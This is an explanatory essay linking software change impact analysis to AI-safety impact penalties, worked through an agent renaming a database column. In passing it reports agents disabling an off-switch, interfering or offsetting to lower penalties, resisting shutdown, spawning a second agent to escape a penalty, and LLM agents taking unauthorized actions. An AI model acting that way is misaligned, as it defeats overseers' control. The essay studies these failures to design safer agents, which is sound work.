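# Predicting the side effects of AI agents' actions with change impact analysis

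## What change impact analysis predicts

Change impact analysis is a family of software engineering techniques for estimating which parts of a system a proposed change will affect. Engineers use these estimates to judge how much work a change will take before they agree to it, to find what else they must edit, and to choose which tests to rerun. AI agents that edit code and run commands need similar estimates, as do AI safety researchers who want to penalize an agent for the side effects of its actions.

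Suppose an agent tidying a company's customer database plans to rename a column from "cust_region" to "sales_region". Service A reads the column through a database query written out in full in its source code. Service B also reads the column, but it builds its query from shorter strings while it runs, so the column's full name never appears in its code. Program C uses the column in a nightly report, but its code is in a separate repository that the agent has never opened. Service D imports the same module describing the table as A does, but never reads the column. Before making the change, the agent runs an impact analysis tool, which follows the recorded links between pieces of code and lists A and D as affected. The agent then renames the column, which breaks A, B and C but not D.

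The case is invented, but column renames are routine. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Schema and Code*, Qiu, Li and Su (2013) examined the histories of ten open-source database applications. They found column renames in all ten, at between 1.3 and 5.1 percent of each project's changes to its schema (the layout of its tables and columns). A purpose-built tool might well have caught B. In *Impact analysis of database schema changes*, Maule, Emmerich and Rosenblum (2008) used static analysis, which reads a program without running it, to extract every query that an application could send to its database. On 62 versions of one commercial product, they missed no effects and raised few false alarms. They tested only that one application, though, and C would still lie outside the code the tool reads. In *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software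 Artifacts*, Seedat (2026) draws on four publicly documented production failures, one of which began with a renamed metric, and argues that any analysis confined to code cannot reach dashboards, data schemas and similar artifacts.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual vocabulary goes back to a 1993 paper by Arnold and Bohner, *Impact Analysis*. The estimated impact set (EIS) contains the parts a technique predicts the change will affect, here A and D. The actual impact set (AIS) contains the parts the change does affect, here A, B and C. *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012), which covers 30 papers on 23 techniques, also gives names for the errors. The false negative impact set contains B and C, and the false positive impact set contains only D.

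Two ratios measure how well the sets agree. With vertical bars for the number of members in a set, and ∩ for the members that two sets share:

precision = |EIS ∩ AIS| / |EIS| = 1/2

recall = |EIS ∩ AIS| / |AIS| = 1/3

Precision is the share of the predicted parts that the change really affects. Recall is the share of the really affected parts that the tool predicted. Many studies fold the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

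F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

Perfect recall is easy to get. If the company runs 40 programs and the tool lists all of them, recall is 1 and precision is 3/40. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) calls such predictions complete by construction and meaningless. F1 scores are low for them, but F1 treats a missed break and a false alarm as equally bad. The people affected would probably disagree, since a false alarm about D takes someone a few minutes to check, while a missed break in C leaves the company without its nightly report.

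Precision and recall also depend on scoring conventions. Arnold and Bohner include the starting point of the change in the estimated set. Counting the renamed column the same way here, as one predicted part and one affected part, raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1/2, although the tool has found nothing new. Recall is undefined for changes that affect nothing, because its denominator is zero, and Musco and colleagues score only changes that make at least one test fail. Their averages therefore don't show how often a technique predicts effects from a harmless change. That number would be useful for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, most of them perhaps harmless.

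### Before the change and after it

*Software Change Impact Analysis*, a 1996 book by Bohner and Arnold, defines impact analysis as the process of "identifying the potential consequences of a change", or of estimating what one needs to modify to accomplish it. Li and colleagues describe this definition as the most widely recognized. Much of the trouble in comparing studies arises because a change's consequences can differ from the edits it requires. A faster sorting routine has consequences throughout a program but may require no further edits. Renaming a column requires edits in every program that uses it, and also in the documentation, even though outdated documentation wouldn't break anything.

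In their textbook chapter *Impact Analysis*, Jönsson and Lindvall quote a longer wording of the definition, which ends with "before it has been made". In practice, researchers have used the term for analysis done either before or after a change. Li and colleagues list cost estimation and impact prediction among the uses before a change, and selecting tests and tracing ripple effects among the uses after it. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis*, Cai and Santelices (2015) call analysis before a change predictive and analysis after it descriptive.

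Describing the impact of a change is easier than predicting it, because the analyst has both versions of the program and can compare them. A predictive technique has only the old version, and often the only information it has about the change is its location. In the standard form of the problem, given by Musco and colleagues, the task is to find which other elements of the source code are affected if one changes an element x. Because this leaves out what the change is, a technique must give the same list for renaming a column as for correcting its comment. An agent usually has more information, since it has already drafted the change and lacks only the results of running it.

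Prediction matters less when a person reviews each change before it takes effect, although even then people are not very good at predicting side effects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, a 2026 vision paper, observes that human reviewers spot local errors easily but struggle to foresee side effects on distant modules. Jönsson and Lindvall cite a study from the late 1990s in which practitioners on an industrial project underestimated the amount of change by a factor of three. Newer tools try to help reviewers. *Rasoi* (2026), for example, maps a codebase and highlights what a coding agent has added, modified or removed, but it only describes changes the agent has already made. If nobody checks the agent's work between actions, an agent that renames the column may build a dozen more changes on top of the rename before C fails that night. The agent's own tests may not catch the problem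 either. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent typically works in one repository and runs that repository's tests, which can all pass while a program elsewhere breaks. It is impractical to follow every action by running every program that might depend on the change. That leaves prediction, and the need for it has revived interest in change impact analysis, a fairly old field.

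### Three meanings of "affected"

To score a prediction, a study needs to know what the change really affected. Researchers have settled this in three different ways.

Many studies define the actual impact of a change as what developers edited. Arnold and Bohner define the actual impact set as the objects modified to make the change. This set is normally not unique, because two programmers can implement the same change differently. In *An Adaptive Approach to Impact Analysis from Change Requests to Source Code*, Gethers, Kagdi and colleagues (2011) examined by hand the methods (named blocks of code) that developers had changed to fix one bug in the open-source program ArgoUML, and arrived at a set of 16. They then ranked the program's methods by the similarity of their text to the bug report. Methods from the set ranked 2nd, 16th, 30th, 37th and so on. The top 30 therefore included three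 of the 16, which gives a precision of 3/30 and a recall of 3/16.

Edits are easy to collect because every project keeps a history of them, but they are an imperfect record of a change's effects. Developers sometimes forget a necessary edit and make it a week later, or commit unrelated work at the same time. Qiu and colleagues checked a random sample of 146 schema revisions by hand. In about 27 percent of them, the code edits in the same commit did not show the effect of the schema change, because the relevant edits were in another commit or the edits in that commit were unrelated to the schema.

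Cai and Santelices instead run the program on the same inputs before and after the change. They record each statement that runs and the value it computes, then mark every statement whose record differs. A method counts as affected if it contains at least one marked statement. In their worked example, the change turns the test "m > 0" into "m < 0". The result of that line flips, two later lines no longer run, and the two methods that contain these three lines form the actual impact set. This set is exact for the inputs that the researchers ran, but it does not cover other inputs. It also does not separate intended effects, such as the corrected behavior after a bug fix, from unintended ones.

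The remaining measure is failed tests. Musco and colleagues planted about 17,000 small artificial faults in ten Java projects, one at a time, and treated the tests that then failed as the actual impact set. Su and colleagues run checks to see which whole components, such as services and libraries, a change breaks, and they call these the change's blast set. A failure is closer to what engineers worry about than a changed value is, but this measure misses any failure that no test detects.

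The rename shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a developer fixes A and B in the same commit as the rename, and another team fixes C later. Suppose also that A's tests query a real copy of the database, B's tests use a stand-in that accepts any query, and D loads the table's column names on import but never uses them. The tool still predicts A and D.

| What counts as affected | Actual impact set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
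|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke in live use | A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| Edited in the same commit | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Execution changed in the repository's tests | A, D | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tests failed | A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

The same prediction about the same change can score anywhere from 0.40 to perfect, depending on what it is checked against. A recall of 60 percent against developers' edits is therefore a different finding from 60 percent against failed tests, and such figures can't be used to rank two techniques. The units also vary. Some studies count methods, others count tests or services, and *DRILS* (2026) applies the same formulas to written requirements. In *Comparison of Different Impact Analysis Methods and Programmer’s Opinion*, Tóth, Hegedűs and colleagues call the notion of an impact set "inexact and context dependent" and note that the algorithms for computing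 it produce quite different results.

None of the three measures reflects how harmful a change is. Recall is the same whether program C produces a report that nobody has opened for years or runs the company's payroll. A change can also do harm without breaking anything. For example, a service may start sending customers' addresses to the wrong partner while every test still passes. Some breakage is also intended. If someone had told the agent to retire service A, A's failure would not be a side effect.

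Change impact analysis and AI safety use the term "side effect" differently. Arnold and Bohner use it to mean an error or other undesirable behavior that results from a modification. In AI safety, it means any effect, harmful or not, that an action has and the task did not call for.

### Impact penalties

An impact penalty, also called an impact regularizer, is a term that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward (the score the agent tries to maximize) in proportion to the agent's measured effect on the world. A penalty could cover damage that nobody thought to forbid. Someone who asks for tidier column names cannot list in advance every program that should keep working, but could perhaps penalize large disturbances in general. For that, the designer needs an estimate of the effects and a baseline to measure them against, often what would happen if the agent did nothing. An impact analysis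 tool returns a list of parts, but a penalty requires an amount, and whether anyone can convert the list into an amount depends on what the penalty is meant to measure.

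## What impact penalties need to know about an action

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty. At every time step the agent receives

agent's reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

where s is the state of the world after the action and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and the weight λ sets how much task reward a unit of deviation cancels. A designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add a third requirement, a model that predicts what the action will do.

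The formula does not separate the effects a task requires from its other effects. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room by the shortest path breaks a vase, and an agent making an omelette breaks eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would also rule out the omelette. Under a penalty, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, and it breaks the eggs because it can't get the task reward otherwise. The agent that renames the database column would likewise be penalized both for the rename and for breaking programs A, B and C. If the task reward is large enough, it should still rename the column, but in a way that keeps the three programs working, which requires knowing that they would otherwise break.

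### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works if the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent can lower its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. They call this behavior interference. A database agent would have the same reason to stop a colleague from deleting old records.

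The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

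*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives a penalty for each effect once, at the action that caused it, and undoing the effect later doesn't cancel the penalty.

But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Program C does not fail until the nightly report runs, and by then the renamed column is part of the baseline. Both papers therefore use inaction rollouts. They simulate a period of doing nothing, once after the action and once without it, and compare the results. The report fails only in the simulation that includes the action, so the agent is penalized for the failure when it renames the column.

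Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent delayed damage that it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalty counts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Similarly, an agent that had already been penalized for breaking C would gain nothing by adding an alias for the old column name.

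These baselines are reference points for measuring impact, not targets for the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline this way, rather than as a standard for judging how well the agent performs.

### Relative reachability

One natural way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

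R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, a state five steps away has 0.59, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and the reachability R is the probability that the agent ever gets to y. A path here is a series of actions, unlike a path in a dependency graph, which shows that one part of a system uses another.

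The obvious penalty, the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(s; s′), reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. If an agent has to break an egg, also setting fire to the kitchen would not increase its penalty.

Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

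The sum runs over all n states y, and each term compares how reachable y is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. Losses count in full, while the maximum with 0 discards gains. Dividing by n gives the average loss of reachability. In an invented example with γ = 1, the agent could reach all 100 states of a small world if it did nothing. Pushing a box to one side cuts off 10 states, for a penalty of 0.10, while pushing it into a corner cuts off 60, for a penalty of 0.60. If neither push allows an exact return to the baseline, unreachability is 1 for both.

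With γ = 1, renaming a column adds no penalty at first, because the agent could rename it back. The penalty comes from the rollout, because by the next morning no action can make last night's report arrive on time. Relative reachability therefore measures lost options, which may be quite different from the number of programs a change affects.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each goal i, let Q_i(a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal, with later rewards discounted, after taking action a in the current state. Then

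penalty = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

scale = Σ Q_i(nothing)

agent's reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. Suppose two auxiliary goals would be worth 10 and 10 after doing nothing, and 10 and 4 after the action. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |4 − 10| = 6, and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. With a task reward of 1 and a weight of 2, the action scores 1 − 2 × 6/20 = 0.4. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, so it scores 0 if it also earns no task reward. An agent that considers only this step will therefore act, but with a weight above about 3.3 it would do nothing.

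If the action had raised the second goal from 10 to 16, the penalty would still have been 6. Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable because it might otherwise disable its off-switch. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to someone shutting the agent down. A shut-down agent can achieve no goals, so disabling the off-switch raises every auxiliary value, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in experiments with the inaction baseline, where agents disabled an off-switch under penalties on losses but not under penalties on all differences. They also point out that penalizing gains can hold an agent back from making desirable changes.

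The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, including the designer's real one, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the designer's. In one of their gridworlds, five random goals were enough. Relative reachability is a special case of this scheme that uses one goal for reaching each state and penalizes only reductions in the agent's ability to achieve those goals.

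### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world where the agent must push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scored behavior from 0 (causing the side effect) to 1 (the best available behavior). Agents under relative reachability and attainable utility penalties took the sushi and scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline. Unreachability scored 0 in the box world with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

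This shows that the bad incentives are real and that design choices can remove them, but it gives little evidence of how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which a designer who had it could have used as the reward.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with weaker versions of it in five gridworlds. They drew 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial and learned the values over 6,000 episodes. Every agent except the unpenalized one and the version without lookahead also had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead.

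| Agent | Leaves crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Leaves moving pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
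| AUP, no lookahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The agent with no penalty passes the vase and pallet tests because those tests check for behavior that a badly designed penalty introduces. Relative reachability fails two tests, but Turner and colleagues ran it with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only. They expected it to pass all five tests with their own design choices, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about whether a penalty should measure states or goals.

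### SafeLife and later tests

Gridworlds with dozens of states are much simpler than a company's software. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. Its levels have billions of possible states, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it. According to the paper, impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing environments.

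A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of that goal the agent could attain. The agent then trained under the penalty for about 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The score for side effects was the distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have formed without the agent.

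| Task | Side effects compared with an unpenalized agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are encouraging, especially because the penalty sometimes did not reduce the agent's task reward. But they are uneven, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP still did better than the unpenalized agent. The researchers were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one.

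They also tried a cruder penalty that roughly counted how many cells differed from the starting state. On the static tasks, it prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better, but the agent earned less reward. On the task where cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. Counting the changed parts of an environment can apparently work when only the agent is changing it.

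Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method, which rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, was similarly hard to scale. The exact version avoided every side effect in the small worlds but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. With a neural approximation, the agent caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three without the extra reward.

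Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) returned to small gridworlds in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. Their penalty used random auxiliary goals and the stepwise baseline, and counted only losses. In one world, where a water vat stood on the agent's shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8 to 99.5 percent. In another, a person was trapped inside the vat, and the agent could free them only by smashing it. The unpenalized agent rescued the person 98.7 percent of the time because the vat was in its way, but the penalty cut that rate to 0.3 percent. Adding a separate reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8 percent.

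Tests of language model agents have mainly counted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorized, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. The same was true of 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A fixed check for each task determines whether the agent stayed within its authorization. AUP's penalty instead measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which one email to the wrong recipient may barely affect.

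### Values without a list of effects

Relative reachability and AUP both work without a list of an action's effects. Krakovna and colleagues' agent initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, and updates its reachability estimates with every move. Turner and colleagues' agent learns the value of each auxiliary goal by trial and error. If an action breaks something that matters to an auxiliary goal, the goal's attainable value falls, and the agent doesn't have to identify what broke.

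This convenience depends on the researchers being able to reset the environment. The agent can smash the vase in episode 40 and find it whole in episode 41. The penalty also depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues calculated using a perfect model of the environment. No company would let an agent break its live database 6,000 times to learn what to leave alone. The agent could train on a copy of the database instead, but whoever makes the copy has to know that program C exists and include it.

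*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP in theory to agents that see only part of their environment, by averaging the auxiliary values over the agent's beliefs about its current state. The average still can't reflect a program missing from those beliefs. Change impact analysis produces a list of effects without assigning them values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces its learned values with arbitrary scores, so a score computed from such a list could at least fit into the formula.

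### Difficulties and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) identifies unsolved problems with an impact penalty's baseline, deviation measure and weight.

Doing nothing is not always safe. An agent driving on a highway will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe plan, and that its purpose is to filter out harm the agent did not cause. This seems right as an account of blame, but the penalty is still measured against the default. If the default is a crash, as they noted in 2018, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A long database migration has the same problem. If the agent stopped halfway through, every program would be left with a half-changed table, and further damage would look small by comparison.

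Lindner and colleagues also want an agent that closes the front door behind it but does not put the rescued vase back on the belt. The 2020 proposal measures impact from the start of the episode, which permits both kinds of offsetting, and rewards every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent has no reason to undo it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the task may also outweigh the penalty for real harm, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent with rewards still to come has a reason to resist shutdown. They instead use a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, forbid the agent to undo those, and let it undo anything else. This requires having such a graph and a task with a definite goal.

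Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which whole plans are compared with inaction over a short window. This gives the agent a reason to tidy up after itself within the window. They worry more about reversing old changes, because other people may now rely on those changes. A month after the rename, for instance, several teams might have written new code that uses "sales_region".

If an environment is so chaotic that small actions alter the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline and incurs a large penalty. The agent then does nothing, unless the designer lowers the penalty's weight so far that real damage is barely penalized either. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting detailed consequences. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two particular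 futures. Naiff and Goel would count only the impact that an agent can predict. The SafeLife results suggest that a penalty can still work in a chaotic environment, perhaps because an auxiliary goal based on a single number ignores most of the detail.

The objection that size is not the same as harm is harder to answer. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The agent chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one lets the toxin out. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning those weights from human feedback. The designer of an AUP agent could also choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about.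 Lindner and colleagues reply that this brings back the problem of specifying values, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

They are right that a penalty must depend partly on human values, and Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion. But a designer may need much less than a full specification of those values. The designer can fairly easily say that payroll matters more than a report nobody opens, but would find it much harder to list every action that could interfere with payroll.

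Rollouts are also flawed, because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action. A rollout of a jump leaves out whatever the agent planned to do to land. A coding agent that renames a column in one step and fixes service A in the next would be penalized for breaking service A, even though it planned the repair. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

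Finally, the designer has to choose the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so that a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the SafeLife experiments, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. The exact weight would matter less under one proposal, in which a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance. A rough estimate might then be good enough.

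Naiff and Goel describe another loophole in penalties on the agent's own abilities. An agent penalized for gaining abilities may be able to create a second agent whose actions the penalty does not count. This could be quite easy for software agents, which can often start other agents.

### A yardstick for estimates

An estimate of an action's effects would have to meet five requirements to do the work of these penalties.

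- It should be comparative. The penalty needs the difference between what happens after the action and what would have happened anyway. If C was going to fail tonight because its server is full, the rename did not cause tonight's failure.
- It should be graded, so that breaking a hundred programs costs more than breaking one, and slowing a program down costs less than stopping it.
- It should weight effects by importance, which people have to supply at least in part.
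- It should extend over time, far enough to include tonight's report and any repairs that the agent has already planned.
- It should tell intended effects from others. The penalties above do this only indirectly, by letting the task reward outweigh the cost of whatever the task requires. An estimate that marked the new column name as requested and C's failure as unrequested would let a designer charge for the failure alone.

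## Static analysis of dependencies in code

The impact analysis tool in the column example worked from source code alone. Six of the 23 techniques that Li and colleagues surveyed are based on this kind of static analysis. They build a dependency graph and typically predict that everything with a path to the changed part is affected. The prediction can be wrong because a path does not guarantee an effect, or because the graph is missing a dependency that exists when the program runs.

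### Building the graph

The code below is an invented, simplified version of program C, which produces the nightly report. The program has six functions. The code omits the definitions of three of them, load_sales, clean_region and send_report, which call no other functions in the program.

```
 1  def main():
 2      report = build_report()
 3      send_report(report)
 4
 5  def build_report():
 6      return str(totals_by_region())
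 7
 8  def totals_by_region():
 9      totals = {}
10      count = 0
11      for sale in load_sales():
12          count = count + 1
13          region = clean_region(sale.region)
14          if region != "TEST":
15              totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + sale.amount
16      print(count)
17      return totals
```

A tool first parses the code into a tree that shows which pieces are definitions, assignments, conditions and calls. It then resolves each call, or works out which function the call could run. Line 2 is easy to resolve because only one function is named build_report. The resolved calls form the call graph.

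Calls to an object's methods are harder to resolve. If line 3 were report.send(), and the classes EmailReport, PrintedReport and FaxReport each had a send method, class hierarchy analysis, a common but coarse approach, would add an edge to all three methods. Rapid type analysis considers only classes that the program instantiates somewhere, so it would drop FaxReport if the program never created one. Variable type analysis also tracks which objects could end up in the variable "report", and might keep only EmailReport. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) explains that, in theory, each refinement removes false edges and keeps all the real ones.

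JavaScript and Python programmers don't have to declare what type of object a variable holds, so tools have less information to work with. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares et al., 2022) studies a tool that tracks functions as values. Alongside the call graph, the tool builds a graph of how the program could copy each function between variables and object properties. If a function could reach the variable or property that a call reads, the tool links the call to that function. PyCG, a well-known tool for Python, similarly goes over a program's assignments repeatedly until it finds nothing new.

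Many tools add edges to the call graph to show how values move and which conditions decide whether a line runs. A line has a data dependence on another line if it may use a value that the other line produced. Line 3 has a data dependence on line 2 because send_report receives the report that build_report returned. A line has a control dependence on a condition that decides whether it runs, as line 15 does on the test in line 14.

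Building the call graph can take longer than an agent can reasonably wait. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran PyCG on six Python applications and their libraries, with between 108,000 and 515,000 lines of code in each analysis. Four of the analyses exceeded the 24-hour limit and the other two failed. Their own tool, JARVIS, took about eight seconds on average because it started from the application's functions and analyzed only the library code those functions could reach.

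### Following the edges

The tool estimates the impact of a change by finding the parts of the code that use the changed part, then the parts that use those, and so on.

```
affected = {changed part}
to_check = [changed part]
while to_check is not empty:
    part = take one item from to_check
    for each user of part:
        if user is not in affected:
            add user to affected
            add user to to_check
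return affected
```

Suppose an agent changes clean_region so that it returns short codes such as "EU" in place of full region names.

| Part the tool checks | Parts that use it | New entries in the affected set |
|---|---|---|
| clean_region | totals_by_region | totals_by_region |
| totals_by_region | build_report | build_report |
| build_report | main (calls it), send_report (receives its result) | main, send_report |
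| main | none | none |
| send_report | main | none |

The estimated impact set contains clean_region and four other functions. It excludes only load_sales, because load_sales uses neither clean_region nor anything that clean_region produces. A tool that used only a call graph would also have excluded send_report, which never calls clean_region, even indirectly, but will now send a report with different labels.

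The tool checks each part at most once, so this step is fast even on a large graph.

### Forward slicing

A function-level graph is coarse. If a change affects one line of a long function, the graph marks everything that uses any part of that function as affected. Program slicing traces dependencies between individual statements instead. A slice starts from a criterion, which Binkley and Gallagher define in *Program Slicing* as a statement and a variable. Mark Weiser introduced backward slices, which collect the statements that could influence the criterion and help a programmer trace a wrong value to its source. Impact analysis needs a forward slice, which collects the statements that the criterion could influence.

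The forward slice of the variable "region" on line 13 includes line 14, which tests the region, and line 15, which runs only if the test succeeds and uses the region as a label. It also includes line 17, which returns the totals, and then lines 6, 2 and 3 in the functions that receive them. Lines 9 to 12 and line 16 are not in the slice, so a change to "region" can't affect the number of sales that the program prints. The function-level graph could not show this, because it treats totals_by_region as a single unit.

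### Effects that never happen

If the agent instead changes clean_region to remove stray spaces, and no region in the database has any, the report stays the same. The tool still lists the same four functions, because a path shows only that an effect is possible.

In real programs these lists can be very long. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (Binkley, Gold and Harman, 2007) computed all the slices of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With the most precise method, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. An engineer could hardly check that much code for every edit, and penalizing an agent for every line in the slice would mostly penalize it for damage it never did.

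The most precise method keeps track of calling context. Suppose the function check_address also calls clean_region. A value that totals_by_region passes to clean_region can return only to totals_by_region, but a tool that ignores context also follows it into check_address. Ignoring context made the slices 50 percent larger.

The average size of a forward slice may overstate the impact of a typical edit. Forward and backward slices taken from every statement in a program must have the same average size, because each pair of statements in which one can influence the other adds one to both totals. The title of Binkley and Harman (2005), *Forward slices are smaller than backward slices*, is consistent with this if most forward slices are small and a few are huge. Most edits would then have a manageable impact set, and a few would appear to affect nearly everything.

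A tool can also shorten the list by accounting for the type of change the agent is making, as in a technique by Sun and colleagues that Li and colleagues describe in their survey. Renaming a function, for example, requires updates only to the functions that call it directly, while changing what it returns can affect the whole chain of callers. Correcting a comment affects nothing. Another technique, by Breech and colleagues, looks at how an effect could get out of a function, such as through its parameters or a global variable. If a function returns nothing and writes no shared data, it can't pass a wrong value back to its callers, so the tool can stop there. The survey also cites a finding that impact sets become more precise when the tool starts from a more detailed description of the change, which an agent can supply once it has drafted the change.

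False edges make the lists longer still, and their effects build up along a chain of calls. When Huang and colleagues checked the graphs of their six applications' own code, 99 percent of the edges were correct for both PyCG and JARVIS. When they scored whole chains of calls from the applications into their libraries, precision fell to 19 percent for PyCG and 35 percent for JARVIS, because every call after a false edge also counts as false.

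### Calls missing from the graph

If line 13 instead called cleaners["region"](sale.region), where "cleaners" is a table that maps column names to functions, the program would work as before. But a tool that can't work out which function the table supplies would add no edge to clean_region, and the search would end at its first step, having found no affected functions. An agent could easily take the empty list as a sign that the change is safe.

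JavaScript programs often look things up by a name they supply as they run, which is called dynamic property access. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of an object with two functions, MyName and MyPhone. The tool they studied can follow a call to obj.MyName() but not one to obj["My" + "Phone"](). JavaScript also causes difficulties when a program runs text as code (using eval), runs a hidden function whenever something reads a property, or calls functions built into the browser, whose code the tool can't see.

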